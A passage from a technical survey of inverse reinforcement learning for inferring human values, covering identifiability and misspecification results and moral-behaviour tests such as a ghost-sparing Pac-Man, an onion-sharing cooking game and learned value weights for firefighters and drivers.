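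He offers no experiment, but he cites extensive neuroscience research that explains motivation as the computation of expected value in a common currency. This research supports the idea that people value some things as means to others, but it is weaker support for the claim that an observer could identify the ends. The scorpion is an easy case because almost everyone wants to avoid being stung. It is much harder to predict whether Miriam would want a drug that stopped her grieving for her father. The drug would spare her pain, which she generally wants to avoid, but she may value grief for its own sake. In the formula, that value would be part of r(o), and an observer could not infer it from her other values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also question the common currency, though they share his view that a machine needs to know people's reasons.

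A further problem, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open, is what a system should do when a person's values rest on false beliefs. Suppose a man values smoking because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health, and would stop if he knew better. A system that traces values back to their reasons would detect the mistake behind his wish for a cigarette, but it would still need a way to decide whether to give him one.

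## 2021–2026: how much of a reward behaviour reveals, and how errors in the model spread

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when an analyst assumes nothing about how a person turns a reward into behaviour. In practice, IRL always assumes a behavioural model. That leaves two questions, which earlier debates often treated as one. If the model is exactly right, how much of the reward would unlimited data reveal? And if the model is slightly wrong, how wrong can the inferred reward be? Since 2021, researchers have proved theorems about both.

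### What one environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answered the question about unlimited data for an agent that follows the maximum causal entropy model. In state s, this agent takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Here Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking the action, V(s) is the long-run value of being in the state, and λ measures how random the agent is, so it does the work of 1/β. Q is the immediate reward f plus the discounted value of the next state. Putting that into the formula, taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

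f(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s,a)·V(s′)

With enough data, the analyst knows the policy π and the transition probabilities T. Cao and colleagues assume that the analyst also knows λ and the discount factor γ, so only V is unknown. They proved that every choice of V gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy, and that no other rewards do.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only four independent numbers per state, or 80 in all. That leaves 20 degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state.

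As an example, suppose a driver keeps coming to a fork. The coast road leads to the beach and the valley road leads into town, and from either place the driver returns to the fork. Let λ be 1 and the discount factor 0.9 per step. Here are two possible rewards:

| | Taking the coast road | Being at the beach | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the road | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes the beach | 0 | 1 | 0 |

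The driver reaches the beach one step after the fork, so the beach is worth 0.9 at the fork. Under both rewards, the coast road is better by 0.9, and the driver takes it 71% of the time. An analyst therefore can't learn whether the driver likes the road or the beach from choices at this fork, however many they observe.

Now suppose a landslide changes the road connections, so the coast road ends in town and the valley road goes to the beach. A driver who likes the coast road itself still takes it 71% of the time, while one who likes the beach takes it only 29% of the time. If the analyst picked the wrong reward, the forecast was perfect before the landslide but is wrong now.

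Moving reward earlier or later along a path in this way, with the right discount, is called potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it never changes how a reward ranks policies as long as the environment stays the same. An analyst with the right model can therefore choose any reward that fits and still give good advice about the old roads.

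A further ambiguity arises if the reward depends on what an action leads to. Suppose a tunnel has a 10% chance of a traffic jam. One driver loses 10 units in a jam, and another loses 1 unit whenever he enters the tunnel. Both lose 1 unit per trip on average, so they behave alike. If the chance of a jam rises to 50%, the first driver's average loss rises to 5 units, while the second's stays at 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Cao and colleagues' analysis doesn't capture this ambiguity, because it attaches rewards only to states and actions.

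### Watching the same person somewhere else

The analyst can also use the landslide to tell the two drivers apart. Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents have the same reward but face sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any decision.

A second discount factor can also distinguish the two rewards. If a less patient driver discounts at 0.5 per step, the beach is worth only 0.5 at the fork, so a driver who likes the beach takes the coast road 62% of the time, while one who likes the road still takes it 71% of the time. But this requires two people with the same reward and different patience, or one person whose patience changes but whose reward doesn't. The analyst also has to know both discount factors.

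The landslide alone does not make the two environments "sufficiently different". Every trip in the example alternates between the fork and a destination, so an analyst can add 0.9 to the rewards for both roads and subtract 1 from the rewards for both destinations without changing any choice, before or after the landslide. That ambiguity disappears if the driver can also choose to stay at the beach after the landslide. Cao and colleagues state the general condition as a system of linear equations.

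They also warn that the result can be numerically fragile. If the second driver's discount factor were 0.89, that driver would take the coast road 71.1% of the time under one explanation and 70.9% under the other. Separating those figures by two standard errors would take about 200,000 observed choices.

An analyst can also reduce the ambiguity by assuming more about the reward. Cao and colleagues give conditions for identifying rewards that depend only on the state. Assuming that the reward has this form rules out the driver who likes the road itself. The assumption is harmless for many engineering tasks, but in moral matters it commits the analyst to one side of a dispute, because it implies that people care only about where they end up, not about what they did to get there.

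Known deadlines also help reveal the reward, under some conditions on the environment. If the driver has to return the car just before reaching either destination, the beach no longer affects the last choice at the fork. A driver who likes the beach then picks each road half the time, while one who likes the coast road still picks it more often.

Inferring human values is difficult because the analyst needs informative changes in someone's circumstances and usually can't arrange them. A man who visits his rich aunt every Sunday may enjoy her company or want the inheritance. If she removed him from her will, whether he kept visiting would probably show which explanation was right, but an analyst couldn't responsibly ask her to do that.

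Changing the circumstances is easier in a simulator. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose which environment an expert demonstrates in next. Their algorithm first goes through each available environment, then picks whichever would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They proved that the error remaining when the learner moves to a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations there can't reduce it.

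They tested this on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, and the researchers then measured its worst shortfall in reward over 1,000 new ones. In one kind of set, all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree. In the other, some were alike and others were unusual. The table gives the shortfall multiplied by 100:

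| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, actively chosen from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

The first two rows count against the usual argument for IRL. An inferred reward transferred worse than copied behaviour when the demonstrations came from only one environment. When the environments were all about equally different from one another, using several made a much bigger difference than actively choosing among them. Active choice mattered more when some environments were nearly redundant.

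In a second test, on small mazes, actively choosing the mazes worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal and so wandered at random, which revealed that no ordinary square was better than another. Running this experiment on people would be unpleasant for them.

These experts behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed, and the algorithm was given their level of randomness. Villin and colleagues show that departing from these conditions adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour under the model. They also cite 2026 work by Hao and colleagues on transferring a reward from one environment to a given target environment. This transfer requires the original data to cover the situations that arise in the target.

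### Which errors each model tolerates

Everything so far assumed that the behavioural model was right. Skalse and Abate asked what happens when an analyst assumes one model and the person follows another. They suppose that the analyst has unlimited data and picks a reward that would have produced the observed behaviour under the assumed model. In their 2023 paper, they judge the result by one of two standards. The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

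The stronger standard matters when a machine can't find or carry out the best policy and has to settle for another. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a summary for a general audience, Skalse and Abate (2023) note that this happens in most complex environments.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the optimal policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
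|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None, and it can fail even without an error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best actions are always the most frequent and every action has some chance | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model performs best. Suppose route A is better than B, and B is better than C, but out of habit a driver takes them 60%, 15% and 25% of the time. An analyst using the Boltzmann model correctly infers that A is best, even though the driver's errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. But the analyst also wrongly infers that C is better than B, so a machine that relies on this ranking will take C, the worst route, if its vehicle is too tall for A.

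The condition about the best actions excludes many ordinary human errors, such as giving in to temptation most evenings. Skalse and Abate also note that an agent following the maximum causal entropy model can fail the condition. Such an agent values having many options later, so it may usually take a slightly worse road because that road has more exits. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality can get this agent's best policy wrong, although researchers often treat the two models as interchangeable.

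None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, by either standard. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would at least give a nearly correct reward, but they left the question open because their two standards only classify rewards as equivalent or not equivalent.

### When costs and benefits nearly cancel

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) used a measure of how different two rewards are, and the results were worse than they had expected. They first remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, such as potential shaping, and scale what remains to the same length. The measure is half the distance between the two results, which is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite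 orders.

They proved that any error in the analyst's discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, can make this distance at least 0.5. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, and at 90 degrees they would be unrelated. The result covers all three standard models and almost any other model with the usual kind of discounting.

To see how a tiny error can do this, suppose that a woman can give up 90.5 units of reward now to gain 100 one step later. She discounts at 0.9, so the gain is worth 90 to her now and accepting loses her 0.5. With β at 1, she accepts 38% of the time. An analyst who knows the size of the gain but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 thinks it is worth 91 to her now. To explain why she usually refuses, the analyst infers that she would have to give up 91.5.

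Now consider a machine that plans for her with the analyst's discount factor. With her real cost, accepting gains 91 − 90.5 = 0.5. With the inferred cost, accepting loses 0.5, so the machine refuses. The inferred cost is off by about 1%, but this error reverses the decision because the two large numbers being compared differ by only half a unit.

This mistake does comparatively little harm if the machine also handles decisions where one option is clearly better. The problem is serious where large drawbacks and delayed benefits nearly cancel in most of the decisions that matter, as they may in medical treatment or education. The discount factor is also hard to measure. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

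They proved a similar result about small errors in the observed policy. For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, no limit on the size of such errors, however strict, can guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. For example, if someone who is almost indifferent between two options takes one 50.1% of the time and the analyst records 49.9%, the analyst infers the opposite preference. The same error would not reverse the inferred preference of someone who takes that option 95% of the time, but a guarantee has to cover both people.

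All of these results are about what an analyst can guarantee, so a single bad case is enough to prove them, and they don't show how common bad cases are. Skalse and Abate note that an analyst who can rule out some rewards in advance may avoid the problem, as long as the right ones are ruled out. For instance, if only one event carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are optimal.

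The one exception is β, the parameter for random error. A wrong β does not damage the ranking in either paper, so an analyst needn't know how consistent a person is. But Christiano was worried about systematic errors, which β does not represent.

### A linear bound, and ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also began with a worst case but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model predicts the person's action probabilities exactly and grows as the model gives less probability to what the person does. They measured error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred weights.

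Their worst case applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions. They construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. Even so, the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

The construction is artificial. Suppose a recording shows a driver pressing the brake pedal 31.4% of the way down. The constructed driver behaves as the model predicts, except that under one reward she is far more likely to choose that exact pressure. This exception covers such a narrow range of pressures that it hardly changes the overall probabilities. But it makes the recording strong evidence for that reward, and an analyst who doesn't know about the exception will choose a different one. Hong and colleagues argue that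 real people are unlikely to have biases exactly where the analyst happened to collect data.

They then rule out such cases with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this assumption,

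expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c measures how strongly behaviour responds to the weights. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound, so every improvement in the model is worth having. The assumption doesn't always hold, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

They also bound the KL divergence for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the analyst assumes γ̃, it is at most

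2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, this comes to about 4.4. A model could have a KL divergence that large if it gave a 1% chance to something the person always does. The bound is linear, as promised, but at this size it offers little reassurance, so the experiments carry more of the weight.

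In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer spot worth 1. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In both cases, the error in the inferred value rose at most linearly with the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, where the position of the landing pad had to be inferred.

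They also recorded ten people playing a version of the game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An analyst who assumed they were near-optimal pilots would therefore infer the wrong position for the pad. As Hong and colleagues mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into the assumed model, the estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

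This is encouraging evidence that small errors needn't be catastrophic with real people. But the task had only one unknown number, and the researchers had set its true value themselves. They also improved the model by blending in the right answer, and a psychologist who corrects one bias at a time may not approach the truth so directly. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference far more than the type or strength of a correctly modelled bias did.

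Skalse and Abate have a more basic objection to Hong and colleagues' measure of error. The distance between two rewards' weights doesn't reliably show how similarly they rank policies. Two rewards with tiny weights can be almost identical and still rank every policy in opposite orders, while a reward and a large multiple of it can be far apart and rank every policy alike. Skalse and Abate also criticise the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which Hong and colleagues made to set ambiguity aside.

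The example of the woman with the discounted benefit shows that the two sets of results are compatible. The analyst did well by Hong and colleagues' measure, because the inferred cost was off by only one unit in about ninety, but failed by Skalse and Abate's, because the error reversed the decision. An error of 1% may be fine for describing what a person cares about, but if a machine acts on the result, the error must be small compared with the differences between its options.

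### When a person doesn't see what the analyst sees

A behavioural model can also be wrong about how a person understands the situation. Earlier sections dealt with features that matter to the person but are missing from the analyst's list. Sometimes the analyst's description instead contains a distinction that the person doesn't make.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes she knows what a bike lane is might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. They call a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal. People simplify because thinking takes effort, so a construal can leave out things that are in plain view.

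In their main example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could walk through some of the buildings, which are unlocked, but she doesn't realise this, so she goes to the restaurant. Standard IRL uses the true transition probabilities, under which the bakery is easy to reach, so it infers that she prefers fast food.

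Rane and colleagues' remedy is to infer the reward and the construal together. For each combination of the two, the observer works out how someone with that reward would act if the world were as she pictures it, and compares this with what she did. They also bound the damage from ignoring construals. The loss in performance is at most

γ·R_max/(1 − γ)² × (largest difference between true and imagined transition probabilities)

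If Alice is certain that an open door is locked, the difference is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 180 times the largest reward. But no policy can gain or lose more than 10 times the largest reward in total, so two policies can never differ by more than 20 times that amount. In the case that motivates the paper, the bound therefore shows only that the loss could be large.

The simulation is better evidence. Rane and colleagues turned the city into a grid of blocks, some with passable notches, and simulated walkers who either noticed the notches or treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, a walker who missed the notches preferred the pink goal but saw a route to it in only one of three grids, so went to the yellow goal in the other two. Standard IRL inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred a preference for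 pink, and did about as well as standard IRL on walkers who noticed the notches.

The researchers then showed the same walks to 100 people and asked them to judge, true or false, whether each walker realised that they could walk through notches and whether they preferred the pink goal to the yellow one. The participants' judgements about preferences were much closer to the joint method's than to standard IRL's.

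This supports the idea that people take one another's understanding into account when they infer what someone wants. But the questions helped the participants, because asking whether the walker knew about the notches suggests that the answer might be no. The researchers also helped the algorithm by giving it the two possible construals. Outside a grid, someone would first have to think of the relevant misunderstanding. Skalse and Abate cite related work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who showed that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

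Mistakes of this kind matter a great deal when inferring moral values. Someone may keep interrupting a shy colleague because she hasn't noticed that he then stops talking. A system that records the interruptions and the silences, and assumes that she notices both, will infer that she doesn't mind silencing him, though she might be mortified to learn that she does it.

### Learning from people who all fall short

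Another way to deal with an uncertain behavioural model is to replace some assumptions about how people make mistakes with assumptions about how large the mistakes are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a group of demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Somebody states an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method then keeps every reward that is consistent with all these limits, and these rewards form the feasible reward set.

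Suppose two roads have non-negative rewards that add up to 1. One driver always takes the coast road and loses at most 0.2 by doing so. The valley road is therefore better by at most 0.2, which means the coast road's reward is at least 0.4. Another driver always takes the valley road and loses at most 0.1, so the coast road's reward is at most 0.55. Together, these bounds put the coast road's reward between 0.4 and 0.55, so neither road is much better than the other, though either could be the better one.

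Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if the new person spends enough time on combinations of state and action that no earlier demonstrator covered, and has a small enough declared shortfall. For example, if the earlier demonstrators covered ten combinations and the new one spends 20% of the time on others, a declared shortfall below 0.02 is enough when rewards are scaled to add up to 1.

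They also give two conditions under which the set comes close to the rewards that make the ideal policy optimal. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to ideal behaviour. The second is that the demonstrators are varied enough that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one person's declared shortfall rules it out. The second condition can hold even if no one comes close to ideal behaviour, but only if the relevant declarations are nearly exact, because a generous limit on the shortfall excludes few rewards.

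Maximum entropy IRL can fail here because it tends to give a high reward to whatever people do often, including a shared bad habit such as speeding. Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which the errors of maximum entropy IRL and of a method that learns from rankings of the demonstrators stayed fixed, even as their own method came closer to the right answer. They report that experiments in a grid world and in fine-tuning a large language model agreed with the theory.

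The set always includes the reward that is the same everywhere, a useless solution that Ng and Russell also had to exclude. Kim and colleagues therefore need an additional rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

Their guarantees also depend on the declarations being true. If the coast road's reward is really 0.7, the driver who always takes the valley road loses 0.4, and declaring a limit of 0.1 permanently removes the true reward from the set. In robotics, an engineer may be able to estimate how far a trainee falls short of an expert. But it is much less clear how anyone could estimate how far a person falls short of treating their family as they should, without already knowing most of what the method is supposed to find out.

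## Tests in moral settings outside driving, up to 2026

Researchers testing IRL on moral behaviour outside driving have mostly used video games and simulations. They usually wrote the true reward themselves, so they could compare the inferred reward with it. But they also had to decide in advance what the moral issue was and which features described it.

### A Pac-Man that spares ghosts

In Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze and dies on touching a ghost. After eating a special capsule, the player can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used IRL to teach a program not to eat ghosts, without stating the rule. They later published the work under a title about teaching AI agents ethical values.

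The demonstrator was another program, trained with an extra penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. It made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. Noothigattu and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations and applied Abbeel and Ng's method with four features: dots eaten, winning, ghosts eaten and dying. As a check, they did the same with a program trained only to maximise the score.

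| Event | Points in the game | Weight inferred from score-maximising play | Weight inferred from ghost-sparing play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Winning | 500 | 0.139 | 0.055 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 0.282 | −0.971 |
| Dying | −500 | −0.949 | −0.234 |

The weight on ghosts has the right sign both times. A program trained on the weights in the last column ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 points on average. The highest possible score without eating any ghosts is 1,370.

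The proportions are less accurate. In the real game, a ghost is worth less than half as much as a win, but the weights inferred from score-maximising play make it worth twice as much. Noothigattu and colleagues say these weights still lead to almost the same optimal policies as the real ones. The ghost-sparing weights exaggerate how strongly the demonstrator objected to eating ghosts. They make eating a ghost four times as bad as dying, whereas the demonstrator's own reward made it at most twice as bad.

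The feature list also made the task much easier. One of the four features was the number of ghosts eaten, so the algorithm only had to find the sign and size of that feature's weight.

Noothigattu and colleagues then combined the ghost-sparing program with the score-maximising one. At each step, a third program, the orchestrator, chooses which of the two makes the next move. It learns to choose from a mixed reward:

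λ × (reward inferred from the demonstrations) + (1 − λ) × (reward from the game)

Both parts include the expected later rewards. After rescaling, eating a ghost lowers the inferred reward by about 930 and raises the game reward by 200. If only those immediate rewards counted, they would balance at λ = 200/1,130, or about 0.18. In the experiment, the program's behavior changed between λ = 0.215 and 0.22. It ate many ghosts below that range and almost none above it, so whether it followed the rule it had learned from the demonstrations depended on the user's choice of λ.

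For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the ghost-sparing program whenever a ghost was scared and the score-maximising one otherwise. This is sensible because the player can break the rule only when a ghost is scared. An observer can also always see which program is in control. Again, the researchers had supplied the relevant fact, since the orchestrator's only information about the game, apart from a constant, was the distance to the nearest scared ghost.

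*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a program that learned to play the same "vegan" Pac-Man from norms its designers had stated explicitly. A rule this short is easier to state than to demonstrate. Learning is more useful for norms that nobody can state, but then the analyst may not know which features to include either. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) describes a maximum entropy method that relies more on the data. It looks for the smallest set of constraints consistent with the demonstrations and also learns their parameters.

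The ghost rule also may not be a moral rule, since an eaten ghost simply returns to the centre of the maze. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) remarks that Pac-Man presumably behaves ethically only insofar as it doesn't eat ghosts. The experiment shows that IRL can learn a constraint that conflicts with the score, but it would have worked equally well for a rule against turning left, given a feature for left turns.

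### Two groups of people sharing onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, recruited and observed 300 US residents, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had led the researchers to expect more altruism from the Latino participants.

Each participant played three one-minute rounds of a cooking game based on Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each scores 10 points for every onion soup they deliver. A soup needs three onions. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further to reach them. The left chef can help the other chef by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this takes time away from making soup.

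In the first round, participants played on the left. They didn't know that the player on the right was a computer program, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants 0.14, a statistically significant difference. In the second round, participants played on the right, and half of them had a partner who shared onions. In the third, they played on the left again, and the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant. Participants who had received help shared significantly more than in the first round, while the others barely changed.

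Oliveira and colleagues trained the AI on 2,958 short trajectories from the first round. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when the participant put it in the pot or on the bridge. Only 476 ended on the bridge. The researchers then used maximum entropy IRL to train a neural network, which learned a reward from 18 numbers they had chosen. Most described the chef's position and direction. The others recorded whether there were onions in the pot or on the bridge, and whether each chef was holding one.

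The researchers trained one reward on each group's data, one on trajectories that always ended in sharing, and one on trajectories that never did. To compare these rewards, they divided each one's average along sharing trajectories by its average along cooking trajectories. The ratio was highest for the reward trained on trajectories that always ended in sharing, followed by the Latino group's, the White group's, and the one trained on trajectories without sharing. The Latino group's ratio was also higher than the White group's in six rearranged kitchens, without further training.

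The groups' order was already visible in the onion counts. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a program that copied each group would also reproduce its average behaviour. They claim that IRL has an advantage because the reward can transfer to a new situation, so the test set outside the kitchen is more interesting.

In this test, the AI has some money and decides at each step whether to give one unit to a poorer player. Both players have random expenses, but the AI's occasional salary is several times larger. The researchers replaced "onions in the pot" with "I have the resource" and "the other chef has an onion" with "the other player has the resource". Under every reward, the AI gets 1 point when it has the resource. When the other player has it, the AI gets 0.27 points under the Latino group's reward and 0.08 under the White group's. The AI also loses 1 point whenever its own balance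 falls to zero.

If the AI runs out of money, it loses the 1 it gets for having something and takes a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. Over a single step, with the Latino group's weight, a gift that would keep the other player from running out is worthwhile if it raises the AI's own risk of running out by less than 13.5 percentage points (0.27/2 = 0.135). With the White group's weight, the limit is 4 points. Consistent with this calculation, the AI with the higher weight donated more often in the simulation.

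Essentially one number transferred from the kitchen to the donation game, and the researchers specified by hand what it would mean there. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this. As a reason for doubt, they cite a study by Cronk in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

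Even the inference from the kitchen is uncertain. Some people may have shared because the other chef's calls annoyed them, and others because they wanted to see what the bridge did. Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino ones. Gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour, according to the paper, so culture may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Altruism is measured in onions shared per soup, so if two people each share one onion, the slower cook looks more altruistic.

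Participants also had little to lose by sharing, because the researchers paid them the same amount however many soups they delivered. Within each group, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so an AI that expected every member to match the group's average would often be wrong. Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system learning from a community could pick up the community's prejudices, and they suggest filtering what the system learns and does.

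*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tries to separate what a person wants for themselves from how much they care about a partner, much as social value orientation does in traffic. It uses a simplified kitchen with three simulated chefs, two of whom work each shift. The inferred rewards then guide an AI partner that maximises

its own inferred reward + λ × the other chef's inferred reward

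When the AI used rewards from a rival method, raising its intended altruism did not help the other chef and sometimes made that chef worse off. A machine can give great weight to another person's interests and still do harm if it is wrong about what those interests are.

### Named values and their weights

The kitchen study inferred a reward and then interpreted parts of it as altruism. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) instead start with named values, such as "efficiency" or "sustainability", and learn a separate reward function for each. They then infer how much weight each agent gives to each value. These weights are the agent's value system.

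Their running example has two routes. The scores are negative because they measure costs:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability still takes the slower highway, because it saves so much fuel. Ranking the two values would therefore predict the wrong route. The weights also depend on the units. Measuring time in minutes instead of hours would make the same driver's weight on efficiency much smaller.

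To learn what a value means, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't use IRL. If an agent always chooses the best of three options, IRL can infer that the other two are worse but not which of them is worst. They use comparisons instead. For each value, the learner sees pairs of trajectories and a number y that measures how much better the first one serves that value:

y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(A′))

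Here A and A′ are the total rewards of the two trajectories for the value in question. A y of 0.5 means the trajectories are equally good, and 0.73 means the first is better by one unit. Training adjusts a neural network's reward function until it reproduces these numbers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the true reward and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, the learned totals can differ from the true ones only by a constant.

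With real people, they suggest asking for ratings and using them in place of A and A′ in the formula. Ratings of 4 and 3 would then give a y of 0.73, as would ratings of 2 and 1. This assumes that each step on the rating scale represents the same amount of the value, and that people mean the same thing by a step when rating honesty as when rating kindness.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then model an agent's total reward as a weighted sum of the learned rewards, one for each value, and use IRL to infer the weights. They use the maximum entropy method from the taxi study, but the weights apply to whole values instead of features such as miles of interstate. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the predicted frequency of each action in each state matches the observed frequency.

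### Firefighters and Shanghai roads

One of their two tests simulates a fire in a high-rise building, with 1,200 states and seven actions for the firefighter, such as evacuating people, containing the fire or preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. Evacuating people during a severe fire serves proximity but may be unprofessional if the firefighter knows little about the building.

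The network learned a reward for each of the two values, professionalism and proximity, from 10,000 pairwise comparisons of trajectories. For any mixture of the two values, the learned rewards ordered at least 98.7% of random pairs correctly, on average. IRL then inferred the weights that six simulated firefighters gave the two values. The firefighters ranged from one who cared only about professionalism to one who cared only about proximity, and every inferred weight was within 0.002 of the true one.

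This is an excellent result, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers computed the observed frequencies from each firefighter's actual policy, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. An observer who saw only a few fires would find it much harder to tell the firefighters apart, since even opposite value systems produced fairly similar totals. Over 50 actions, the firefighter who cared only about professionalism scored 4.9 on professionalism and 2.9 on proximity, while the one who cared only about proximity scored 4.3 on professionalism and 3.5 on proximity.

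The other test is again route choice, on a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai. The researchers defined sustainability as low fuel use, comfort as low discomfort, which rises with speed in their model, and efficiency as short travel time. They gave the learner exactly these three quantities as features, so it learned what the values meant almost perfectly.

For all ten simulated drivers, the inferred reward reproduced the driver's routes exactly, apart from ties. The inferred weights were less reliable, as these five cases show:

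| True weights: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | Inferred weights | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the model gives it 15% of the weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that roads with low fuel use tend to be fast, so different weights on the two values can produce the same routes. The simulated drivers also never made random errors, which probably made it harder to see how strong their preferences were.

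The method couldn't reliably tell a concern for sustainability, the only one of the three that is clearly a moral value, from a wish to arrive early. This confusion is harmless for recommending routes on this network. But if electric cars changed which roads used the least energy, the model could wrongly predict that the driver in the second row would make a detour to save energy.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the relevant values and that everyone understands them in much the same way. They note that this can fail. Fairness, for example, means a balance of give and take in some contexts and an equal division of work in others. Their model treats values as measures of how good an outcome is, and represents norms only through their consequences, such as the chance of punishment. An agent using the model would therefore still steal from Arnold and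 colleagues' shop if the chance of getting caught were low enough, unless theft was bad in itself under one of the named values.

The researchers also assume that other motives matter only when an agent's values leave two options tied. A real firefighter may hold back out of fear, and a method with only two named values would have to count this as professionalism. They have tried a similar framework on real data for one-off choices, but say they have not yet run experiments with real data on sequences of decisions.

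### Rewards learned from comparisons

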